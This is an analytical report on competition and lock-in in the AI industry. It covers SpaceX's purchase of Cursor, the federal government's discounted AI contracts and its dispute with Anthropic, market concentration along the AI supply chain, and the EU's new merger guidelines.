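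This concern is weaker because Anthropic and OpenAI collect similar records through Claude Code and Codex. Their data is probably comparable in variety and volume, which the European Commission considered in its Fitbit review. Cursor's data is unusual because it covers several companies' models in one product, but that doesn't give SpaceX a clear lead over competitors whose models were already better.

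Smaller AI developers without a popular coding tool have less data comparable to Cursor's. They could try to buy such data elsewhere, but Cursor is no longer an independent company that might sell it to them. To object on this ground, an authority would have had to show that Cursor would have sold them its data if it had stayed independent.

Some of Cursor's customers, such as satellite companies whose engineers write software in it, compete with SpaceX, which could now use their code to its advantage. The government raised a similar concern about rival insurers' claims at Change Healthcare. A satellite company can protect itself more easily than those insurers could, by switching tools or by insisting on a contract that forbids Cursor to use its code for anything except providing the service.

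### Whether SpaceX could shut out rival models

AI companies reach customers through Cursor, and SpaceX could remove rival models from it to push users towards Grok. Suppose Cursor earns $10 from a customer who uses Anthropic's models, and the combined company would earn $15 if the same customer used Grok. If Cursor drops Anthropic's models, the combined company gains $5 from each affected customer who stays and loses $10 from each who leaves, so the change is profitable only if more than two-thirds stay.

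Customer lock-in seems unlikely, because leaving Cursor is much easier than leaving VMware. A developer's code normally sits in ordinary files that any editor can open, and VS Code looks familiar to anyone who uses Cursor. GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex are established alternatives. A large company may need weeks to approve a new tool and train its staff, but it doesn't have to rewrite its software.

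Anthropic also pays SpaceX far more than Cursor earns. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. After the first three months, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore lose this income if it treated Anthropic badly in Cursor. But the contract also gives SpaceX power over Anthropic, which would struggle to replace so many chips in three months. The purchase of Cursor didn't create that power, but owning a competitor to Claude Code gives SpaceX a new reason to use that power.

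SpaceX is more likely to favour Grok within Cursor than to remove rivals' models. Cursor could make Grok the default, set a lower price for it, or add rivals' new models a few weeks late. Cursor expects SpaceX's chips to make its models cheaper to run, and customers would gain if it passed on the savings but lose if it raised the price of rival models to make Grok look cheap. An outsider who sees only the prices can't easily tell which has happened.

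IPWatchdog published *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* before SpaceX exercised its option. The article concluded that a purchase would probably increase competition and that the overlap between the companies was marginal, though xAI had its own coding model and Grok competed with Composer. Both companies trailed the leading AI developers. Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who took over most of the AI division's engineering, had publicly called the company "clearly behind".

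This is a reasonable conclusion for 2026. The entrenchment theory needs a dominant buyer, and SpaceX's strength in rocket launches gave it no obvious advantage in coding tools. If Cursor helps Grok catch up, Anthropic and OpenAI will face a stronger competitor. Cursor might have competed independently in models, but that would have been expensive. Cursor's cash at the end of its financial year was $2.7 billion (Fortune, 2026), less than Anthropic's chief executive had expected a single leading model to cost.

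The loss of a neutral seller is harder to dismiss. Before the purchase, Cursor earned money by offering whichever models its customers preferred, much as Arm did by licensing to every chipmaker. Its new owner has its own preference among those models. Developers can avoid the consequences by switching tools, but they first have to notice that Cursor is steering them.

### Rival models in Cursor since August

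When the purchase closed, Cursor promised customers more capable models at lower cost and pointed to Grok 4.6 as an early result. It did not publicly promise to keep offering rival models or to treat them equally. Little public information has appeared since then about whether rival models' prices, placement or release dates in Cursor have changed, and no authority is known to have required SpaceX to report this information.

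The rivals could also withdraw their own models from Cursor. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a competing code editor, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. The OpenAI purchase later fell through. Anthropic now has similar reasons to be wary of Cursor, but it still earns money from developers who use its models there, and it depends on SpaceX for chips.

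## Frontier AI models in the US federal government

A developer who dislikes what SpaceX does with Cursor can install another editor in an afternoon. A government department that has given an AI assistant to tens of thousands of employees has more to move or replace, including employees' saved work, the assistant's security approvals and its links to the department's databases. Two recent events give some idea of how hard switching is for agencies. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which once supervised federal mainframe purchases, began offering AI models to other agencies for about a dollar. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

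### The one-dollar offers

GSA uses a programme called OneGov to negotiate one price with a technology company for all federal agencies. On 6 August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for all its staff for a year for a total of $1. GSA had previously listed the product at $191 per user a year, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

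Other companies matched or undercut OpenAI within weeks:

| Supplier | First offer, per agency | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 for a year | Half off the price of use, from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 for a year | Extended to 31 October 2026, then 40% off the price of use |
| Google | $0.47 for a year | The same price, extended twice, now to 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 for 18 months | Still running, until March 2027 |

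By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to a GSA official in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That figure does not show how many people used them. GSA also credits the AI offers with about $1.4 billion in savings, but the $1 price did not save money for agencies that would not have bought the tools at $191 per person.

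Smaller suppliers could not match these prices. Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform, protested the deals to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) nine days after the first one (Bell, 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). The offers stayed in force.

### The offers as a bid for locked-in customers

Mike Horton, a former acting AI chief at the Department of Transportation, thinks the suppliers wanted agencies to build their work around the products and then find it too hard to leave. He told FedScoop that the price could later go from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute" (*GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*).

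In the two-year example of lock-in, the service costs the supplier 60 a year and is worth 100 a year to the buyer. However high the switching cost, the supplier can charge at most 100 in the second year, for a profit of 40. Competition for the first contract therefore pushes the first-year price down to 20 but no lower.

If customers stay for three years, the first year can be free. When switching suppliers costs a customer 60, competing suppliers charge 0, then 80, then 100, for a total of 180, the normal cost of three years. A free year therefore makes sense as a bid for locked-in customers if suppliers expect them to stay for several years and expect leaving to cost them about as much as a year of the service.

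That second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If an employee costs the government $60 an hour, three hours spent rebuilding prompts and saved projects in a new assistant cost $180, nearly as much as the old yearly subscription. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, calls this behavioural lock-in. In a university webinar reported by FedScoop, she said she would weep if she had to delete her Claude account with her projects in it.

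### The offers as ordinary trials

Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchase. Many agencies had several companies' assistants at once, which supports her account, since a careful buyer would compare them that way. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, pointed out that an agency paying full price would also have had to pay for integration, so integration was not a hidden cost.

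The suppliers had other reasons to charge almost nothing. Unused accounts cost them very little, and FedScoop notes that the deals followed months of efforts by technology executives to improve relations with the Trump White House.

The public terms left the later price open, which weakens the interpretation of these offers as trials. Google's reseller said only that customers would have to renew at a price per user. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and its price would depend on the number of users. Anthropic's page gave only the date when access would end. A buyer who knows the later price can decide during a trial how deeply to adopt the product, but these agencies had to guess what they would pay.

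### What the renewals cost

The first renewals look little like the feared price rise. OpenAI's new agreement, announced in September 2026, gives agencies half off tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. GSA lists no minimum order, spending commitment or access fee. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user a month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). Anthropic agreed to similar terms in October, with a 40% discount.

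Suppose that in an agency of 1,000 people, 900 each use $2 worth of tokens a month at list price and the other 100 each use $100 worth. The bill is $11,800 a month, or $5,900 after OpenAI's discount, which is about $71,000 a year. That is far more than $1 and far less than the $191,000 the old subscription cost. The 100 heavy users account for 85% of the bill, so a few more heavy users would put the agency over budget. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites the research firms Gartner and Forrester on this budgeting problem. Gartner adds that suppliers are not open about how they count tokens.

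Paying by use makes it easier to leave a supplier. An agency that sends half its work to a competitor halves its bill at once, unlike a customer of Microsoft's office bundle. But a 50% discount off the list price doesn't cap what the agency pays, since the supplier can raise the list price. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) cites the mention of "most-favored pricing" on GSA's website as some protection against this. The agreement also requires OpenAI to give GSA figures on use and savings, and it includes a review after one year. Those figures should help GSA negotiate in 2028.

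Google has not yet set a lasting price for Gemini, and its 47-cent offer will run until February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The longer period at a low price benefits agencies, but it also gives their staff more time to get used to Gemini before anyone knows what it will cost.

The largest long-term commitment so far is the Department of Transportation's five-year, $89 million contract for Google Workspace, an office software suite. Google and its reseller said savings from OneGov had made the contract possible. About 50,000 employees still had to move to Workspace in early 2026, so the contract costs at most about $360 per employee a year. The department will probably find it harder to replace its email and document software than to replace a chatbot.

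### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tried to avoid depending on one AI company. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation*. But Anthropic's position was unusual because a partnership with the software company Palantir had brought Claude into classified work in 2024.

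Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon had accepted these limits in its contract, then asked to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree, and Anthropic refused.

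President Trump then told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from military platforms, PBS reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Taken literally, his statement would have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power.

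Lock-in usually worries buyers because the supplier can raise the price, but in this case Anthropic insisted on limits to what the Pentagon could do with its product. The Pentagon chose to leave, which suggests that Anthropic had little hold over it, at least outside the systems where the Pentagon needed the six months.

### What leaving Claude cost the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff access to Claude in December 2025. It cut off that access on 2 March, the first working day after the order, and told employees to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead. The State and Treasury departments also stopped using Claude that day.

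Thousands of HHS employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, an official told The Hill (2026). The official said that equivalent tools existed but that staff had lost a lot of work. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, who said that colleagues had spent a year learning to write prompts for reviewing scientific studies and that losing Claude would "wipe out 18 months of efforts".

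Much of this loss came from the speed of the order. With three months' notice, employees could have exported their chats and moved their code. They would still have needed retraining, though prompts written for one model often work reasonably well on another. Agencies that waited may have lost less. Nearly three weeks after the order, several agencies had received no formal guidance beyond the president's social media post, and some still allowed Claude.

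By October Claude was back at HHS. The department announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition to keep the existing service running, saying that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). Tillipman said this seemed to be an admission of dependence, and doubted that such general services justified a contract without competition.

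Tillipman's doubt is reasonable, because in March HHS had told the same employees that ChatGPT and Gemini would be adequate. But the notice is weak evidence that HHS is technically unable to switch. Anthropic's $1 offer was about to expire, GSA had not yet announced a replacement, and HHS wanted the contract only as a bridge to a competition in which it plans to choose several suppliers. After March, officials may also have preferred not to interrupt everyone's work again. That disruption is a real obstacle to switching, and the one that a year of nearly free use would be expected to create.

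### Classified systems and Maven

Replacement was harder inside military systems. Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, was running Claude when the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, according to The Next Web. The war began one day after the president's order, so the military was relying on a product from a company its leaders had just called a security risk.

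The six months were an upper limit set before the work began, so they do not show how long it took. Still, the contrast with the few hours at HHS is informative. Users of a chat assistant can just open another one, but engineers replacing the model in a targeting system have to reconnect the new one to the same data and test that it handles the same tasks at least as well. They can also use only models approved for classified networks.

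The Pentagon's direct spending understates this dependence. It paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, a figure that probably leaves out use through Palantir. If replacing Claude took ten engineers six months, at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $1.5 million, three-quarters of that sum. A small contract can therefore be expensive to leave when other software depends on it.

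In 2026 the Pentagon made an agreement with eight AI suppliers for classified work. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* says this prevents lock-in. The agreement should make any one model much easier to replace. It does less to reduce dependence on the companies that connect the models to the military's data, since a ninth supplier's model would still have to work with Palantir's software.

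### The two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures against the company were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked them but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On this view, the government may reject a supplier's terms as a customer, but it may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for insisting on them.

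On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The court relied on a broad reading of a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Meanwhile GSA was selling Claude to civilian agencies at a discount.

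The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any company that updates and hosts its own model has the same ability, so the argument would also apply to any replacement for Claude, unless the Pentagon ran a fixed copy of the model itself.

### Where switching was hard

| What had to change | Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
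| The model | HHS staff could use ChatGPT and Gemini at once | Low |
| Saved work and habits | Lost chats and code, a year of prompt training at the FDA | Moderate, and worse without notice |
| Security approval | Only approved products can handle government data | Low if a competitor already has approval, otherwise a barrier |
| Data links and the integrator | Up to six months to remove Claude from military platforms | High |

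The FDA's own assistant, Elsa, had the easiest transition. It had run on Claude but also offered Gemini, so the agency could make Gemini the main model while both were still available. The employee quoted above thought Gemini was worse for scientific work, but nobody had to learn a new program because the agency had built Elsa so that it could switch models, much as programmers can in Cursor.

Security approval is a barrier to switching suppliers that the government can largely remove. FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, began giving priority to AI companies, and by early 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini for Government and the AI search engine Perplexity all had its lowest level of approval. Each supplier needs to be approved only once, and each additional approved supplier makes the government's threat to leave its current one more believable.

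### Federal rules on lock-in

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which directs agencies buying AI to protect themselves against lock-in through contract terms such as data portability and clear pricing. That August, GSA presented the $1 ChatGPT offer as supporting the memorandum, although the public terms gave no price for the second year.

An older rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, warns officials about "buying-in", when a supplier bids below cost and expects to recover the loss on later contracts. The usual defence is to agree on later prices at the start. Tillipman argued in March 2026 that agencies would lose their bargaining power by the time they renewed, and should settle the terms while the offers lasted. GSA got reasonable terms from OpenAI and Anthropic anyway, probably because the two were competing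 with each other and with Google. The agreement with OpenAI now fixes a discount for 27 months, which is closer to what the rule recommends.

Portability terms would have helped HHS only a little in March, because a right to export every chat is much less useful if employees have one afternoon to do it. The Dutch court that ordered Broadcom to support Rijkswaterstaat addressed this problem by giving the agency up to two years to leave. At HHS, however, the customer ended the service abruptly, so the useful protection would have been a minimum notice period that bound the government.

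GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. It was free until GSA began charging in September 2026 (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). A shared platform makes it easier to compare and change models, but it also lets GSA remove a supplier for every agency using it at once, as it did with Anthropic in February.

GSA has also been drafting a standard clause for AI contracts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the revised version in August 2026, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft have commercial reasons to want such models in government, since they sell the chips and computing power that run them. But the objection is a good one on lock-in, because an agency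 can run an open model on any cloud or on its own machines, and the developer cannot later withdraw that copy, change it or raise its price.

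## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the main takeovers in the preceding cases, competition authorities stopped only Nvidia's purchase of Arm, which Nvidia abandoned before any judge ruled. The table compares the takeovers with the cases that involved no merger, in which a regulator or a large customer tried to reduce dependence on a supplier.

| Case | What the company acquired or relied on | Could an authority act? | Harm examined | Outcome | What followed |
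|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and WhatsApp | 600 million users and their data | Yes, because Facebook asked for a single EU review | Weaker competition in messaging, social networks and advertising | The EU cleared it | Facebook linked the accounts and paid a fine |
| Google and Fitbit | Health and exercise data | Yes | Better ad targeting by a dominant firm, worse access for rivals | The EU cleared it on ten-year promises | No published finding of a breach |
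| UnitedHealth and Change | Insurance claims data | Yes | Use of rival insurers' data | A US judge allowed it | A cyberattack cut off doctors' payments |
| Broadcom and VMware | Customers who could not leave quickly | Yes | Worse compatibility with rivals' server cards | The UK cleared it, the EU on conditions | Customers reported steep price rises |
| US federal mainframes | Programs written for one maker's machines | Yes, as the buyer | Dependence on IBM | Tenders for new contracts | Smaller computers changed the market more than the tenders did |
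| Munich | Programs that needed Windows | Yes, as the buyer | Dependence on Microsoft | The city moved to Linux | The city voted to go back |
| Microsoft and Amazon in the UK | Cloud customers and business software | Yes, without a merger | Obstacles to switching, licence charges to rival clouds | Voluntary promises on fees | A decision on designating Microsoft is due by February 2027 |
| Nvidia and Arm | Processor designs that rivals needed | Yes | Foreclosure of other chipmakers | Nvidia withdrew | Arm began funding its own chips |
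| Nvidia and Groq | A licence and key staff | Unclear, and nobody filed | None beforehand | The deal went ahead | A US investigation into its structure |
| Investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | Shares, cloud contracts, information | Not in the UK, nor in the EU for Microsoft's stake | None in a merger review | No ruling on harm | Both developers found more suppliers |
| SpaceX and Cursor | Users and records of their work | Yes, in the US | Not public | The deal closed | Little information about rival models in Cursor |
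| AI in US agencies | Staff habits, saved work, links to data | Yes, as the buyer | Lock-in after nearly free trials | Renewals at 40% to 50% off | The health department returned to Claude |

Authorities fell short in different ways. In some cases they had no power to review the deal, in others they could not show that the deal would cause harm, and in others the remedy protected people other than those who later complained. A reform that addresses one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

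### Deals that no authority could review

Size and legal form largely determine whether an authority can review a deal, but both are poor guides to how important the deal is. Anthropic's British sales were too small for the CMA to review Amazon's investment, and Nvidia filed nothing for Groq because it took a licence and hired staff instead of buying the company.

Wider powers to review mergers might change fewer outcomes than their supporters hope. Authorities reviewed four deals that could easily have escaped them, and cleared all four without conditions. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, Apple's of Shazam and Nvidia's of Run:ai reached the European Commission through referrals, and the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger. The Commission did block Illumina's purchase of Grail, but that decision did not survive a court challenge. The reviews may still have been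 useful, because a company that expects a review may never propose its most anticompetitive deals.

The larger loss from not having a merger review may be information. The FTC had to issue special orders to learn what the cloud companies planned to do with what they got from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a merger review, regulators would have requested documents showing those plans before the contracts took effect, when the terms were easier to change.

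### Harm that was hard to prove

The Fitbit and Change cases both concerned what a company could learn by adding someone else's data to its own. Google accepted a binding data silo and an outside monitor, while UnitedHealth kept a firewall policy that it can rewrite. Google's dominance in search advertising explains part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from who made the decision. The Commission could block the Fitbit deal without going to court, so Google had good reason to offer remedies before a court looked at the evidence. The American government had to persuade a judge to block the Change deal.

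Merger tests depend mainly on how likely harm is, and less on how large it would be. Suppose a dominant company buys a start-up. There is a 30% chance that the start-up would otherwise have become a strong competitor, in which case the deal costs customers £1 billion, and a 70% chance that the deal just improves a product, which is worth £100 million to customers. On average, customers lose £230 million, yet an authority that must show harm to be more likely than not has to allow the deal.

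The Furman report recommended weighing the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, but Parliament did not change the test. The objection to this approach is that seven out of ten deals like this one would have done no harm, and that the £1 billion of harm is at least as much of a guess as the 30% likelihood. The second point seems stronger, because an authority with no reliable estimate of either number could use the formula to justify almost any decision.

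### Remedies that protected someone else

In each case, the measures taken left other problems or risks unaddressed. Broadcom's promises protect Marvell, a maker of server cards, but the complaints since have come from VMware's software customers. Google's silo keeps Fitbit's data out of advertising, though the economic model of data-driven mergers suggests that the danger may lie in health services. Judge Nichols ordered UnitedHealth to sell a claims-editing product, but doctors later suffered from an outage at a different part of Change. In Britain, Microsoft and Amazon cut the fees for leaving their clouds, but those fees are a small part of the cost of leaving.

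An authority can impose a remedy only for harm it has found, so the remedy won't cover anything its theory of harm leaves out. Such an omission isn't necessarily a mistake, because server security and the price an existing monopolist charges mostly fall outside merger law, and better drafting would not have changed that.

Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm was an easier case for the authorities. Many large companies relied on Arm's chip designs and could explain the danger in detail beforehand. The authorities also didn't have to design a remedy, because Arm could carry on as an independent company. A start-up running out of money has a weaker alternative to being acquired, and customers of an AI product may not know what they stand to lose.

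### Market shares along the AI supply chain

Merger law applies to acquisitions, not to market share that a company gained by selling a better product or entering the market first. The next table gives recent shares for each layer of the frontier AI supply chain and how the leaders reached them. The last column is the sum of the squares of the listed shares, which is a minimum for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

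| Layer | Leading suppliers | How they got there | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | Growth, helped by buying Cymer, its supplier of light sources, in 2013 | 10,000 |
| Chip factories (revenue, late 2025) | TSMC about 70%, Samsung about 7% | Growth | 4,900 |
| AI chips (computing power, late 2025) | Nvidia about 60%, with Google and Amazon next | Growth, helped by buying Mellanox in 2020 | 3,600 |
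| Cloud infrastructure (worldwide revenue, late 2025) | Amazon about 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | Growth | 1,400 |
| Models (business spending on model access, 2025) | Anthropic about 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | Growth on investors' money; Google also bought DeepMind | 2,800 |
| Chatbots (website visits, January 2026) | ChatGPT about 65%, Gemini about 20% | Growth | 4,600 |

The estimates come from the research firms TrendForce for factories, Epoch AI for chips, Synergy Research for cloud and Similarweb for chatbots. The figures for models are from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. These sources measure different things, so comparisons between layers are rough. Shares in models and chatbots can also change a lot within a year. Nvidia's share is higher if one counts only chips that companies can buy, because Google and Amazon use many of their own chips in their data centres.

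Most of each company's position in the table came from its own growth rather than from acquisitions. If authorities had blocked ASML's purchase of Cymer and Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, ASML would probably still have become the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, though perhaps some years later, and Nvidia would still have CUDA and its GPUs. Google's purchase of DeepMind is the clearest exception, because it brought in a research team that has led much of Google's work on AI.

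Cloud computing has the lowest index and some of the best-documented lock-in. Geography partly explains this, since the index for infrastructure is about 2,500 when calculated from the midpoints of the ranges the CMA found for Britain and the European Economic Area. An index of market shares also doesn't measure how hard it is to leave a supplier, which was the main subject of the CMA's inquiry.

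Merger review can still stop these numbers from rising. If Google bought the rest of Anthropic, the index for models would rise by 2 × 40 × 21, or 1,680 points, and an authority could object without a novel theory. That protection is useful in a layer with three leading companies.

### The EU Merger Guidelines of December 2026

The European Commission's new merger guidelines, adopted on 7 December 2026, replace separate guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027. Germany and France had pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen presented the guidelines as help for European companies that want to become global champions. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera warned that they were no "blank cheque" for oligopolies or monopolies, according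 to El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026).

The European Commission's merger guidelines cannot change the law, and Business Quarter's *Europe overhauls its corporate merger guidelines* (2026) notes that the Commission will still ask whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition. The guidelines bind the Commission unless it can justify departing from them, but the EU's courts can interpret the law differently.

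Over the past ten years, more than 99% of the European Commission's merger decisions were clearances, and about 95% of those clearances had no conditions, according to its press release of 30 April, *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026). These figures understate the Commission's influence because they leave out deals that companies abandoned during a review, as Nvidia did with Arm. Still, they show that only a few deals a year can depend on the wording of the guidelines.

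In the April draft's theory of entrenchment, a firm that is dominant in one market gains control of assets in a way that raises or reinforces barriers for rivals in that market or closely related ones. These assets can include products, skills and data. They matter most if they are scarce, unique or otherwise important for competing, or if the target might itself have challenged the buyer. The draft excludes assets with "no plausible connection" to the dominant firm's core market. In *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”*, a Wolters Kluwer blog article, a researcher at the European University Institute expects few buyers to benefit from that exclusion, since a large technology company can plausibly connect almost any two products.

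The law firm Cleary Gottlieb makes a related criticism in *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), arguing that the Commission set no clear limit on the theory when it blocked Booking's purchase of eTraveli. Booking has appealed. If the EU's General Court rejects the theory, the new guidelines won't make it valid.

The draft gives ecosystems as one of its main examples of where entrenchment can occur, and cites Google's Android. Critics wanted the Commission to consider this kind of connected set of products in the Fitbit case.

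Several other parts of the draft bear on data and customers:

- Sensitive data about competitors can be a problem in more kinds of merger than before.
- A "dynamic foreclosure" theory covers a firm that would lose money at first by cutting off rivals, but gain later because those rivals need scale, data or a critical mass of customers to survive.
- Portfolio effects now include a wider range of products that gives the merged firm more bargaining power over its customers, even if it doesn't shut out competitors.
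- Minority shareholdings can count if they weaken a firm's reasons to compete.

Cleary Gottlieb points out that EU courts require stronger evidence for predictions about the more distant future. That limits dynamic foreclosure in particular, because the theory assumes the profit comes years later.

### What the "Innovation Shield" covers

The Innovation Shield protects some purchases of small innovative companies from any objection. Which conditions apply depends on how the two companies' work overlaps.

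| Overlap between buyer and target | Condition in the April draft |
|---|---|
| None now or expected, including in closely related markets | The shield applies |
| One side's research project and the other's existing product | Market share of no more than 40%, and at least three other firms with comparable independent projects |
| Research projects on both sides | At least three other firms with comparable independent projects |
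| General research capabilities | Combined share below 25%, both in the field of research and across the industry |
| Supplier and customer, or other closely related markets | Combined share of no more than 40% |

An established company that buys a start-up with a research project can use the shield even if it fails the test in the second row, unless it is the largest firm in the market or a "gatekeeper". Gatekeepers are the large platforms that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

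If a start-up had a promising inference chip and only two other firms had comparable projects, AMD could buy the start-up and use the shield, because Nvidia is larger. Nvidia couldn't use the shield, even though it isn't a gatekeeper. A purchase by Nvidia would face an ordinary review, and probably an entrenchment case as well.

The Wolters Kluwer article concludes that the shield mostly helps smaller firms catch up, while entrenchment makes merger control stricter for the leaders. It adds that this stricter treatment could protect whichever gatekeeper is already ahead, because gatekeepers often move into each other's markets to compete, and buying a start-up is a quick way to do so.

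The Commission's announcements in April and December list nearly the same elements. In April the Commission said the shield covered "small innovative companies, including start-ups and R&D projects". In December it said the shield covered research projects and innovative start-ups, without the word "small". EUbusiness reproduces the December list, which includes the Commission's first guidance on "killer acquisitions", purchases meant to shut down a future rival's product. Ribera had promised in September to explain more clearly how resilience could help a merger win approval, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

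### How the earlier deals would fare

The review of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp would change the most. Meta is a gatekeeper, so the start-up exception would not help it, and the Commission could argue that a messaging app with 600 million users was a potential rival to a dominant social network. The Commission would still have to prove that dominance, which was easier to believe in 2014 than it is now. Because WhatsApp's sales were so low, the Commission could still review the deal only after a referral.

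Google would probably have to make at least the same promises about Fitbit. The Commission's reasoning in 2020 was already close to an entrenchment argument, and the emphasis on ecosystems would give it stronger grounds to examine whether Fitbit strengthened Google's position in phones and watches together.

UnitedHealth's purchase of Change was an American deal, but a European company might propose a similar one. The draft's treatment of competitors' data would suit such a case, since the complaint against UnitedHealth was about what an insurer could learn from its rivals' claims data. Entrenchment would fit less well, because it requires the buyer to be dominant in a related market. The American evidence left unclear how much the extra data was worth, and a European case would have the same gap.

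The draft would help VMware's customers less than they might hope. It covers deals in which either merging firm is dominant, and VMware may well have been. But Broadcom's most disputed bundle contains only VMware's own products, so the Commission could not easily attribute it to the merger. Portfolio effects would be relevant if Broadcom had used its other software to get better terms from the same customers. A plain price rise on an existing product would still not fit any theory of harm.

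The guidelines don't change the reach of merger control. A licence from Groq or an investment like Amazon's in Anthropic doesn't become a merger just because the Commission has a better theory about it. The passage on minority shareholdings helps only when a deal the Commission can review also involves such a stake. SpaceX could still buy Cursor, because the deal probably fell below the thresholds and SpaceX was behind in AI models.

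### The order to Google, which needed no merger

In 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with rival AI services and to open its Android operating system to them. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which puts standing duties on gatekeepers. Gatekeepers must give competing search engines access, on fair terms, to data about what people search for, what results they see and what they click. They must also let other companies' products use the same operating system features as their own products. The Commission opened two proceedings in January to spell out what these duties mean for AI, and the Act gives it six months to finish each one.

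The Commission could act without waiting for Google to buy anything or proving that Google had harmed anyone. In September 2025, almost five years after the government sued, an American court also ordered Google to share some search data, but only after finding that Google had broken the law.

The order also differs from the Fitbit silo in spreading the benefit of the data rather than limiting it. If a rival chatbot's developer learns which of ten pages people read after asking about a tax form, it can improve the chatbot's answer without making Google's worse.

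Privacy limits how useful the data can be. Google must anonymise it, and rare searches are the most likely to identify someone. Google has said that about 15% of the searches it sees each day are new. If it withheld every search that only a few people had ever made, competitors would get plenty of data about common topics such as football scores but little about unusual medical questions, where they need the most help. If it withheld too little, someone might work out who had made a search. Google argues that rules of this kind put users' privacy and security at risk, though it also has a commercial interest in keeping the data to itself.

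Access to Android matters because an assistant that can't read the screen, respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps is a worse product than Gemini on the same phone, however good its model is. The order addresses this disadvantage much more directly than a merger remedy could. But it covers search and phones, not the chips, computing power and money that a new AI developer also needs.

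The ban on abuse of dominance can also apply without a merger, but the authority has to prove an abuse after the fact. The Commission adopted guidelines on exclusionary abuses on 3 September 2026. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) explains that they bind only the Commission but may guide national courts and authorities.

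### The case for structural limits

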